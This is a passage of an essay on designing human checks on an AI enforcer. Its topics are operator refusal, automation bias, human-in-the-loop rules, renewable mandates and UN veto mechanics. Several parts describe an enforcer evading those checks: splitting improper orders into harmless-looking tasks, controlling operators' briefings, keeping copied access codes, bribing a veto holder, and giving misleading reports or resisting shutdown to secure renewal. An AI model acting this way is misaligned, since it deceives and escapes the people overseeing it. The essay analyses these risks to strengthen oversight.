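People can also refuse to carry out a valid ruling. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament impeached him eleven days later. When investigators came to arrest him in early January with a court warrant, he used his security service and police to keep them away from his residence. Yoon claimed that the investigators had no jurisdiction over insurrection and had applied to the wrong court, but the Seoul High Court rejected both claims in April 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in July and found that the guards' barbed wire and human-chain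 drills were not legitimate security work, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*.

The investigators arrested Yoon on 15 January 2025, at their second attempt, when most of the guards did not resist. That delay did little damage, but one as long could be disastrous if guards were protecting a laboratory that was about to release a virus. People who obstruct a valid ruling also tend to argue that it is invalid, and the courts took eighteen months to reject Yoon's argument with finality.

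The founders of an AI enforcer would therefore have to say when its operators may refuse. Korean courts considered a related question after Yoon told a press secretary to issue guidance containing false claims about martial law. The trial court held that presidential secretaries had to carry out an instruction even if it was based on false information. The High Court ruled instead that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions. The trial court's rule could make operators more dependable for an enforcer. The High Court's rule lets them refuse, but it requires each operator to judge what is lawful, perhaps within minutes.

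### Why rulers need so many people

Forethought notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who have often been reluctant to follow illegal or immoral orders. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe similarly sees a government's human staff as a check on its leader. A leader who could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him would escape that check. He could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers, keep the economy running during a general strike, and discard the allies who had helped him.

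In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the law professor Matthew Tokson applies the argument to policing. A largely automated police force needs far fewer officers, so a commander who wants to control a city by force has fewer people to win over, and in the extreme case none. Tokson adds that human officers can reveal abuses they have seen or taken part in. If an AI enforcer closes a laboratory, an officer who has been inside can tell the holders whether it really contained a pathogen.

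Needing many people's cooperation gives less protection than it seems to. Forethought notes that a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. It also argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers, who are themselves loyal to democratic institutions, expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If soldiers instead expected the others to support a coup, they might go along with it even if most of them disliked it.

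Machines might also refuse orders. Tokson assumes that automated systems will obey their commanders, but Forethought wants developers to train military AI to reject illegal orders. It admits that this is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal, and leaders have an interest in obedient weapons. Even if the training worked, it would be more useful against a human sponsor than against the enforcer. If the same developers built both the enforcer and its robots, one mistake in training could affect them all.

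### What the soldiers did in Seoul

Tokson's main example of human restraint comes from the night of 3 December 2024, when Yoon sent troops to take over the National Assembly, whose members could vote to end martial law. In Tokson's account, lawmakers and their staff barricaded doorways and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. He pulled it away and pointed it at her, but backed down when she asked whether he was ashamed, and Tokson argues that shame would not have stopped a machine.

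News reports support the claim that soldiers held back. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes them hesitating in front of angry citizens who blocked their way with bare hands. But the forces Yoon sent did much of what he wanted. Special forces smashed windows and scuffled with protesters, according to Dayton Daily News' *Yoon Suk Yeol removed as South Korea's president over short-lived martial law*. The Korea Times (2025) reports that police blocked the entrance, forcing some lawmakers to climb over walls. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the protesters who filled the streets and the lawmakers who got around the barriers. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) also describes lawmakers breaking through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police.

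Senior officers testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building. Yoon said he had sent the troops only to keep order. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, found that he had ordered lawmakers removed to prevent the vote. It attributed parliament's quick action to citizens' resistance and to the half-hearted way soldiers and police had done their duties. This is probably the fairest summary of the night. Tokson is right that the soldiers' restraint mattered, but it might not have been enough without the crowd.

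A few hours of slow, reluctant work by the soldiers were enough, without a mutiny, because parliament had the legal power to end martial law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* recounts that 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end it around 1 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration, and that Yoon lifted it at 4:30. Operators who stalled an AI enforcer's orders would similarly need a body that could meet quickly and cancel those orders, or they would only delay the overreach.

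The Boston Globe points out that the paratroopers had grown up learning about South Korea's years of military rule through films and novels, which may also have contributed to their restraint. A new enforcement agency would lack that background. Even after its AI enforcer had kept the peace for thirty years, the operators might have no comparable story about what happens when people obey it too readily.

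### Counting refusals

Suppose that an enforcer has 100 human operators and that a particular order needs at least 80 of them. Each operator refuses with probability 0.3, independently of the others. On average 70 comply, which is ten too few. The chance that at least 80 do so is

P(X ≥ 80) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 80 to k = 100,

where X is the number who comply and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k operators from 100. The result is about 0.016, so the order goes through less than 2 per cent of the time.

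If automation takes over some of the work, so that any 50 operators are enough, the order goes through more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The operators are no more willing to obey than before, and on average 30 of them still refuse.

| Operators needed out of 100 | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1.6% |
| 75 | 16% |
| 70 | 55% |
| 65 | 88% |
| 60 | 99% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% |

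Nearly all of the change happens as the number of people needed falls from 80 to 60. In this example, people would almost never stop an enforcer that still needs 60 of them to carry out its orders, even though it looks heavily dependent on them.

Shrinking the workforce weakens the check even if the required share stays at four fifths. With 50 operators, of whom 40 must comply, the order goes through 8 per cent of the time. With ten operators, of whom eight must comply, it goes through 38 per cent of the time, and with a single operator, 70 per cent. A larger workforce blocks the order more often because 30 per cent of operators refuse on average, and the order fails if more than 20 per cent do. If each operator refused with probability 0.1, a larger workforce would block the order less often. It would go through 93 per cent of the time with ten operators and 99.9 per cent with a hundred.

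The founders can choose how many operators must comply so that most improper orders fail and most proper ones succeed. If each operator refuses improper orders 30 per cent of the time and proper ones 5 per cent of the time, requiring 80 out of 100 to comply stops nearly all the improper orders and almost none of the proper ones. Requiring all 100 would be too strict, because even a proper order would then succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The method works only if the operators can tell the two kinds of order apart. Soldiers can see that they are being told to clear a parliament, but a technician told to disconnect one server among thousands may have no idea what it does. An enforcer could therefore get an improper job done by dividing it into harmless-looking pieces.

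The calculation also assumes that the operators decide independently. Suppose instead that the enforcer sends them all the same briefing, which convinces either all of them or none, so they comply or refuse together. Each operator still has a 0.3 chance of refusing, but the order now goes through 70 per cent of the time, up from 1.6 per cent, and the hundred operators provide no more protection than one.

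A message can also get an order carried out without convincing every operator. If it reduces each operator's chance of refusing from 0.3 to 0.15, and the operators otherwise decide independently, the order's chance of success rises from 1.6 to 93 per cent. An enforcer that wanted to overreach would therefore gain a great deal from controlling what its operators read. An aggressor who wanted to stop the enforcer would too, since a forged warning that an order was illegal could make the operators refuse all at once.

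### Whether the operator really decides

A refusal rate of 0.3 is an assumption, and people may refuse far less often when the order comes from a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists call excessive trust in automated advice "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

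In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues put participants in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images of targets, decided which were enemies and which were civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with them, they changed their minds more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They were not trained soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often real operators would defer to a robot.

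In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025), Lauren Kahn argues that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a "false sense of security" and that human control can make matters worse. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier, because the computer flies that part better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn would rely more on testing, training and clear rules about responsibility.

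An earlier experiment by Kahn and Michael Horowitz, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gives some support to training. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. It is doubtful that anyone could learn enough to judge a superintelligence in the same way.

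Deferring to a superintelligent enforcer might also be sensible. If it were right about hidden laboratories 99 times out of 100, an operator who overruled it on a hunch would usually be wrong. Kahn's catapult example applies well to questions of fact like this, but less well to whether anyone should take the action at all. A soldier in Seoul did not need better intelligence than his commanders to doubt that he should drag out lawmakers. Operators are therefore likely to be a better check on flagrant overreach than on false evidence, and founders might accept some extra mistakes in return for that check.

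People can also take the step a system depends on without understanding what it will do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes two such accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet after its operator had less than ten seconds to react. The army then kept the launchers on standby so that nothing would fire until a person took a deliberate step. Later an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the change automatically started an engagement and the battery hit another friendly aircraft. The launchers had needed a human order to fire, but the officer who gave it either did not know it would start an engagement or forgot under pressure.

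### A legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee the people who oversee weapons time to think. It distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the weapon takes it, and a human "on the loop", who can only interrupt a weapon that is already acting. Only the first arrangement makes the weapon depend on human cooperation. The group reports that under time pressure, on-the-loop supervision tends to turn into rubber-stamping.

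Its proposal would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and defences that had to act without delay would be exempt. The group chose five seconds because research suggests that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

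There is little evidence for the five-second minimum. One of the studies behind it tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and recognising traffic is a different task from deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an enemy. In its own account of the Tornado accident, the group also says that an operator with less than ten seconds could not exercise real control, yet it proposes a legal minimum of five. The group does concede that five seconds is the bare minimum and that operators also need training, a display that explains the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

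The more useful part of the proposal is its default rule, which would make the weapon wait for a human decision unless somebody justified removing that step. At present, people often have to justify keeping it. An AI enforcer's mandate could use the same default, with a much longer wait for most of its work.

Tokson proposes a stricter rule for police robots. They should never use deadly force to protect themselves, and a human operator should direct most uses of it to protect civilians. The ban on lethal self-defence would suit an AI enforcer, which might otherwise treat a crowd outside its data centre as an attack on the peace.

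Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. It would also limit how many such weapons one person commands, by putting different groups of weapons under different officers or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. The rule about citizens requires human cooperation where refusal is most valuable, while still allowing machines to be used against foreign invaders. This rule is hard to apply to an enforcer with authority over the whole world, because no one would be a foreigner to it. Its founders would need another boundary, such as allowing machines to destroy missiles and unmanned weapons but leaving any use of force against people to human operators.

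### Which tasks can wait

Much of an enforcer's work would be slow enough to leave time for human decisions. The United Nations Security Council imposed a trade embargo four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the embargo took months to have much effect. Nuclear inspectors working under the stricter agreements known as Additional Protocols usually give 24 hours' notice before visiting a site. Waiting a few hours for a person to decide would make little difference in either case.

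| Task | Time available | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Days to months | Decide on them and carry them out |
| Inspections | Hours to days | Visit the site and check the enforcer's evidence |
| Seizing chips or laboratory equipment | Hours to weeks | Carry out the seizure and keep what they seize |
| Stopping a cyberattack | Seconds to minutes | Set limits beforehand and decide whether a block continues |
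| Stopping a missile | Seconds to about half an hour | Arm the defences beforehand and decide on any counter-attack |

Seizures are the most difficult of the slower tasks, because suspects can use the delay to move their equipment or burn their samples. A group close to releasing a virus might leave the police only hours to act. The enforcer could reduce this problem by watching continuously, which it can do without human help, and alerting the police early.

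Cyberattacks and missiles can move too fast for people to respond. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that used no AI, infected more than 90 per cent of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. A long-range missile takes around half an hour to travel between continents, but a battery defending against a shorter-range one may have seconds. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation allows for this by exempting urgent defences, and any realistic mandate for an AI enforcer would need a similar exemption.

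The exemption can still be narrow. An enforcer might be allowed to shoot down a missile on its own but need soldiers to attack the country that launched it. It might block malicious traffic for an hour, after which the block would end unless human engineers renewed it. People would be too late to prevent a mistaken first response, but the enforcer would need them for anything further.

Founders would have to consider what the exempt machines could do as well as their intended purpose. The Patriot batteries were meant to stop enemy attacks, but they also destroyed friendly aircraft. An enforcer with automatic control of every air-defence missile in the world could prevent anyone it chose from flying. It could also act without human cooperation whenever it classified a task as urgent. Someone else should therefore decide which tasks are exempt, well before an emergency.

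An enemy may also cut the link between the enforcer and its operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, because a weapon that must wait for approval becomes useless when its communications fail. Mistakes are also most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back. For each task, the founders would need a separate default rule for what the enforcer does when it loses contact. They might let a missile shield keep firing at incoming missiles for a limited time, but require a machine that disconnects data centres to stop until its operators could reach it again.

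## Mandates that people can end

People can also restrain an AI enforcer by giving it a mandate that expires unless they renew it, as long as suppliers, operators or the enforcer itself will respect the expiry.

### What a mandate has to settle

Suppose thirty countries create an enforcer to prevent engineered pandemics. Its mandate covers inspecting laboratories and closing any that make a dangerous virus, but not arresting people or restricting travel. The mandate lasts two years, and twenty of the thirty delegates, one from each country, must vote to renew it. If they don't renew it in time, by default the enforcer may keep watching laboratories but not close them. It then has ninety days to hand its keys and evidence to a body the founders named at the start.

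Someone also has to decide what "dangerous" means. If the enforcer decides, it can widen its own scope without a vote. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests having a panel settle such ambiguities, as courts do with statutes. The panel could be made up of people, AI systems, or people with AI advisers. The paper also suggests telling the enforcer to simulate a panel and follow the agreement its members would reach. That would be quicker, but to check the simulation, people would sometimes have to put the same question to a real panel.

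A short term lets holders respond sooner to overreach but gives them more renewal deadlines that they could miss. Suppose each renewal has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing by accident, even though most holders want enforcement to continue. The chance of at least one lapse in ten years is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of renewals in that period.

| Term | Average wait between an overreach and the next renewal | Chance of an accidental lapse in ten years |
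|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 months | 33% |
| One year | 6 months | 18% |
| Two years | 1 year | 10% |
| Five years | 2½ years | 4% |
| Ten years | 5 years | 2% |

Lengthening the term from one year to two nearly halves the risk of a lapse and adds six months to the average wait. Lengthening it from five years to ten lowers the risk by only two percentage points and adds two and a half years to the average wait, which seems too long for such a small improvement. The average waits are based on the assumption that overreach happens at random times. An enforcer that plans ahead would overreach just after a renewal, and the holders would have to wait the whole term.

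### Approval by Congress

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), O'Keefe proposes a mandate of this kind for the US government's own AI systems. Congress would ban AI from the government's most easily abused functions, then lift the ban one system at a time.

O'Keefe's argument begins with what he calls "scalable subordinates". Human staff check a president partly because they must obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. A wicked employee can do only limited damage, but one AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, and its makers could build it to obey every order without fear of prison or disgrace. The Senate confirms only the most senior officials because it has no time to examine everyone below them. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who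 runs the department, and he thinks Congress should examine that design with similar care.

He also doubts that Congress could write adequate rules in advance. He has argued that government AI should follow the law, but a clever system could exploit gaps in the law without breaking it. Legislators would find it easier to judge a particular system than to define a good one. They could reject it for poor "character", much as senators weigh a nominee's past conduct and temperament.

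Congress would start by listing the Protected Use Cases, the functions in which AI could threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would do little good. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. Many other agencies could keep using AI without asking permission. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It would probably uncover thousands of unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could also use it to prosecute its opponents while sparing its friends, and the victims would struggle to prove selective prosecution.

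Within the Protected Use Cases, the law would prohibit any AI system that Congress had not explicitly authorised. O'Keefe compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular army out of domestic policing unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. He would make standing exceptions for classes of system that seem unlikely to endanger liberty, perhaps including narrow AI, and for development and testing, since an agency cannot propose a system it has had no chance to build. Congress would pay generously for prototypes so that companies would take part despite the risk of rejection.

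The president would then send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system, its test results and safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which later modifications would be allowed. After negotiation, Congress would approve that deployment by ordinary legislation, and the ban would still apply to everything else. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. For especially risky systems, Congress could make the approval expire on a set date, through a sunset clause, or end if any required safeguard is broken.

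O'Keefe mentions sunset clauses only as an option, but much of Congress's later control would depend on them. A permanent approval, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's permanent funding, would stay in force until Congress passed a new law, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a president could keep the system with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. Congress cannot avoid this by letting one house cancel the approval, because the Supreme Court ruled out such "legislative vetoes" in 1983. With a sunset clause, the president would need both houses to renew the approval when it expired.

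Cancellation for a broken safeguard is less dependable because someone has to establish that the safeguard failed. The penalties also depend on someone enforcing them, and federal prosecutors work for the same executive branch that would be breaking the ban. O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, under which the Justice Department appears never to have prosecuted anyone.

The objection O'Keefe finds most compelling is that Congress is too weak and divided to judge complicated AI systems, and that its quarrels could cripple the government. He accepts the concern but replies that automating the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight would almost certainly be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to troop numbers and daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases.

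O'Keefe would also give Congress expert help from a new Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO. The office would have some shared nonpartisan staff, plus separate majority and minority staffs so that each party had advisers it trusted. It would examine how developers had built and tested each system, run some of its own evaluations and let members try prototypes in a secure setting. O'Keefe wants Congress alone to control the office, because relying on the executive's experts would leave Congress dependent on the branch it was checking.

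O'Keefe's reply answers the complaint about expertise better than the one about gridlock, and he doubts that CAIRO would "wake Congress from its current slumber". The default ban partly addresses gridlock, because a deadlocked Congress would approve nothing. The government would go without useful tools, but dangerous ones would also stay banned. That protection would last only while the government could manage without the tools. Once an AI system had replaced most of an agency's investigators, legislators might renew its approval because nobody else could do the work.

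### Changing an enforcer's rules

The night watchman proposal would let the major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus, which is meant to make either change difficult. The rule would not name the United States and China, because they may no longer matter much in a hundred years. An old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power would cause the same trouble today. But without names, somebody must decide which countries count as major powers. If the night watchman decided, it could choose whose consent was needed to change its duties or retire it.

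A consensus rule also applies the same test to changes with very different risks. Requiring wide agreement before giving an enforcer a new duty is sensible, since a few countries might otherwise turn it against the rest. But if retiring the night watchman also requires consensus, one major power can keep it running after all the others have lost confidence in it. Founders could require consensus to add a duty and a lower threshold to remove one, although a bloc of aggressors might then remove the ban on invasions.

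*Article XIV* of a draft AI treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of the treaty's Executive Council approve new definitions and methods of implementation. Changing the purposes of the articles or the voting procedures would take a formal amendment. Majority approval suits technical terms that go out of date quickly. But a new definition can also change what an enforcer may do. A council that redefined "dangerous virus" broadly enough could give the enforcer authority over every hospital laboratory.

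Forethought worries that a code for its nightwatchmen in space could halt moral progress if it is too broad and too hard to update, and that rogue actors could alter it if it is too easy to update. As the universe expands, remote settlements will eventually stop receiving messages, so the last update to reach them will be permanent. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system and the galaxies have lost contact. Physics, rather than a vote, would determine that date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* comes closer to a renewable mandate when it recommends making new arrangements for global governance "explicitly temporary".

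The space supplement to *AI 2040* discusses markets and votes as ways of deciding which acts to prohibit. It also says that an ASI might have to think hard to work out exactly what terms such as "torture" and "slavery" cover. People could therefore vote to ban slavery and still leave the ASI to decide much of what the ban covers.

On Earth, *AI 2040*'s Plan A relies on bargaining between governments. In its version of 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, a practice is banned everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

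A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is hardly a decision procedure. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing power, with no settled way to resolve a disagreement first. The critic also doubts that either country would let other nations cast the deciding vote. One of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better structure, and still thought that handling cases one by one would improve on the present situation. That may be true of a treaty between governments, but an AI enforcer needs a firmer rule because its operators have to know at any given time whether they should still obey it.

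*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a later, much larger transfer of authority. Around 2040, once people are very sure that their AI systems are aligned, they give them the "sovereignty layer" of government. The AI systems then control the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them for a leader who attempts a coup. Human leaders keep the "policy layer" because the aligned systems continue to let them. People's authority would then depend on the AI's good behaviour, whereas under a renewable mandate the AI needs people's votes to stay in power.

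Alexander would not rely on human agreements indefinitely because they tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Renewal dates would give an AI enforcer's opponents regular opportunities to end it.

### Peacekeepers sent home

United Nations peacekeepers have worked under revocable mandates for decades. The General Assembly sent its first emergency force to Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France invaded. The force patrolled the Egyptian side of the border because Israel refused to host it. On 16 May 1967 Egypt asked the force to leave its border posts. U Thant, the UN secretary-general, answered that he would treat a request for a temporary withdrawal as a request for a complete one. Two days later Egypt told the whole force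 to go, and U Thant agreed the same day. On 22 May President Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked. The fighting killed fifteen peacekeepers who had not yet left.

Critics argued that U Thant should have delayed, perhaps by calling the General Assembly into session. He replied that the force had no right to stay without Egypt's consent. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied many of the troops, were also ready to withdraw them. The force's soldiers, about 3,400 and lightly armed, could not have held off the Egyptian army.

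His defence is persuasive, but the arrangement let Egypt end enforcement even though the force was there partly to keep Egypt's army away from the border. If an AI enforcer's authority in each country depended on that country's consent, a government planning an invasion could dismiss it first. The dismissal would at least serve as a warning, as Egypt's did nearly three weeks before the war. U Thant's refusal to consider a partial withdrawal may also have made matters worse, since historians disagree about whether Nasser originally wanted the entire force to leave. A mandate could also allow those who can end enforcement to suspend one duty, or all duties for a month, so that they could try a smaller step first.

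The UN force in southern Lebanon is leaving more slowly. The Security Council created it in 1978 and renewed it repeatedly, in recent decades usually for a year at a time. In August 2025 Lebanon wanted the force to stay, but Israel and the United States wanted it to end. The Council voted unanimously to renew the mandate for the last time, until 31 December 2026, and gave the force a further year to withdraw. The United States could have ended the mandate immediately by vetoing the renewal, but it did not have to, because the other members preferred a fixed end date to the risk of losing the force at once.

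Sixteen months' notice gives the Lebanese army time to prepare, which nobody had in Sinai, but armed groups also learn how long they need to wait. An AI enforcer that behaves well in order to win renewal would also lose that incentive once it knew its term was final. During its last months, the holders would need something else to withhold, such as money or operators.

They would also have to get their authority back in practice. Peacekeepers hand over their bases and go home, but an AI enforcer could return access codes and keep a copy. The founders would need to change the codes, inspect the machines and take custody of any weapons while the enforcer still had a reason to cooperate. Another system or agency would have to take over monitoring before the enforcer stopped, unless the holders were willing to go without it.

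### Renewal or revocation

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A decision on a matter such as peacekeeping needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. If the Council controlled an AI enforcer's mandate under this rule, any permanent member could block the renewal of a mandate that was due to expire, but could also block the revocation of one that continued by default.

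| | If the Council must vote to renew | If the Council must vote to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement continues if | Nine members vote to renew and no permanent member votes against | One permanent member vetoes revocation, or at least seven members do not vote for it |
| Enforcement ends if | One permanent member vetoes renewal, or at least seven members do not vote for it | Nine members vote to revoke and no permanent member votes against |

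A single permanent member of the Security Council can veto the renewal of a mandate that would otherwise expire, or the revocation of one that would otherwise continue. Suppose that each of the fifteen members supports the enforcer with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that nobody abstains. Renewal needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. Getting those four is almost certain, so the chance of renewal is about 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and a very popular enforcer would lose its mandate about four times in ten. If each member instead wants to remove the enforcer with probability 0.9, revocation also succeeds only 59 per cent of the time, and a very unpopular enforcer would survive about four times in ten. Real governments bargain before they vote and do not decide independently, but the veto still favours the outcome that follows if no resolution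 passes.

Permanent members have used renewals to settle unrelated quarrels. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force that was helping to prevent war in Macedonia, although thirteen members voted to keep it. China argued that the force had finished its work, but Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a few weeks earlier. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted to protect peacekeepers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. The other members agreed to a one-year exemption in July, and the mission continued. A country could demand similar favours whenever an AI enforcer's mandate came up for renewal, and the demands would grow as the world came to rely on it.

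The sanctions on Iraq show the opposite problem. The UN Security Council imposed them in August 1990 without an end date, so lifting them required a new resolution. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or end them, partly because of the harm to Iraqi civilians, but the United States and Britain could each block a resolution to do so, a power lawyers call the "reverse veto". The main sanctions lasted until after the 2003 invasion.

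Diplomats made deliberate use of the reverse veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Council suspended its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, they would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto could only block the resolution that Iran needed. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to continue the suspension won only four votes in September, and the sanctions returned that month, although Russia and China denied that their return was lawful. Founders could copy the mechanism so that a complaint of overreach would end an enforcer's authority after thirty days unless the holders voted to continue it. They would have to limit who could complain, or any hostile government could start the thirty-day countdown.

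The default rule also determines whom the enforcer has to win over. To secure renewal, it needs nine votes and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members. It therefore needs between four and nine of the ten elected members, depending on how many permanent members abstain. Elected members serve for two years, so it would often have new governments to persuade. To prevent revocation, it needs only one permanent member to use its veto. It could offer that government lenient rulings or intelligence about its rivals, and the other fourteen members could not revoke the mandate even if they knew about the bargain.

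A simple majority without vetoes would make the default rule matter less. If all fifteen members voted, the enforcer would need eight supporters either to win renewal or to defeat revocation, so the default would affect the result only when some members abstained or were absent. No single government could end enforcement or protect a corrupt enforcer, though the great powers would probably refuse to create an enforcer they could not veto.

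## How dependence rewards an enforcer for shaping opinion

An enforcer that needs people's votes, money or labour can earn them by doing its job well. It can also get them by changing what people think of its work, which can benefit the enforcer even if gaining power is not one of its goals.

### The path through people's beliefs

An enforcer might have a two-year mandate to prevent engineered pandemics. Its actions and reports affect what the delegates believe, and therefore how they vote on whether it can continue. Suppose it would prevent ten outbreaks in the next term, only two of which the world would prevent without it. A speech that raises the chance of renewal from 80 to 90 per cent then prevents 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8 outbreaks on average, so an enforcer whose only goal is to prevent outbreaks has good reason to give it. The calculation is the same if the speech is misleading, so only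 something else in the enforcer's mandate or training would keep it honest.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a more ordinary example, in which an AI that manages a company's supply chain resists being shut down at a busy time because it can't manage supplies while it is off. Giving an AI kinder goals does not remove the problem. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase people's power over their own lives, but notes that it might manipulate their beliefs or refuse to let them pause it if doing so increased human power overall. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats such side goals as something to manage, because they come with having any goals at all.

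Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to find these motives before anyone builds the system. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has one node for the agent's decision, others for the things in the world that matter, and one for utility, meaning whatever the agent tries to maximise. Arrows run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for the enforcer is

conduct → holders' beliefs → renewal → mandate fulfilled.

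Another arrow runs straight from conduct to the fulfilled mandate, because closing a dangerous laboratory protects people whatever they think of it.

An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if influencing X, by itself, would change how much utility it gets. To test for one, imagine that the enforcer's laboratory work stays exactly as it is, but the holders come to believe what they would have believed after a more alarming report. If that changes the expected utility, the enforcer has a control incentive on their beliefs. In symbols, the condition is

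E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U(X_d) is the utility when X takes the value that decision d would have given it and d affects nothing else. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy, so that the incentive does not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent happens to follow.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to utility. The holders' beliefs and the renewal vote both lie on such a chain. The opinions that holders had before the enforcer acted do not, because the enforcer cannot change them, even though it would gain if they had been friendlier. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced this restriction because an earlier definition counted things the agent could not achieve. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*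 (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which gave that earlier definition, recommended the diagrams as a way to see which "influence points need extra protection". For an enforcer, the holders' beliefs are an obvious candidate for that protection.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a way to remove a control incentive. A system that recommends posts to win clicks has an incentive to control its users' opinions, since it may get more clicks from people it has made emotional. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the users. Founders could likewise train an enforcer on votes predicted from the holders' views at the start of the term. But an enforcer, unlike a recommender, has to tell its holders what it has done since then, and this training would give it no reason to do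 so.

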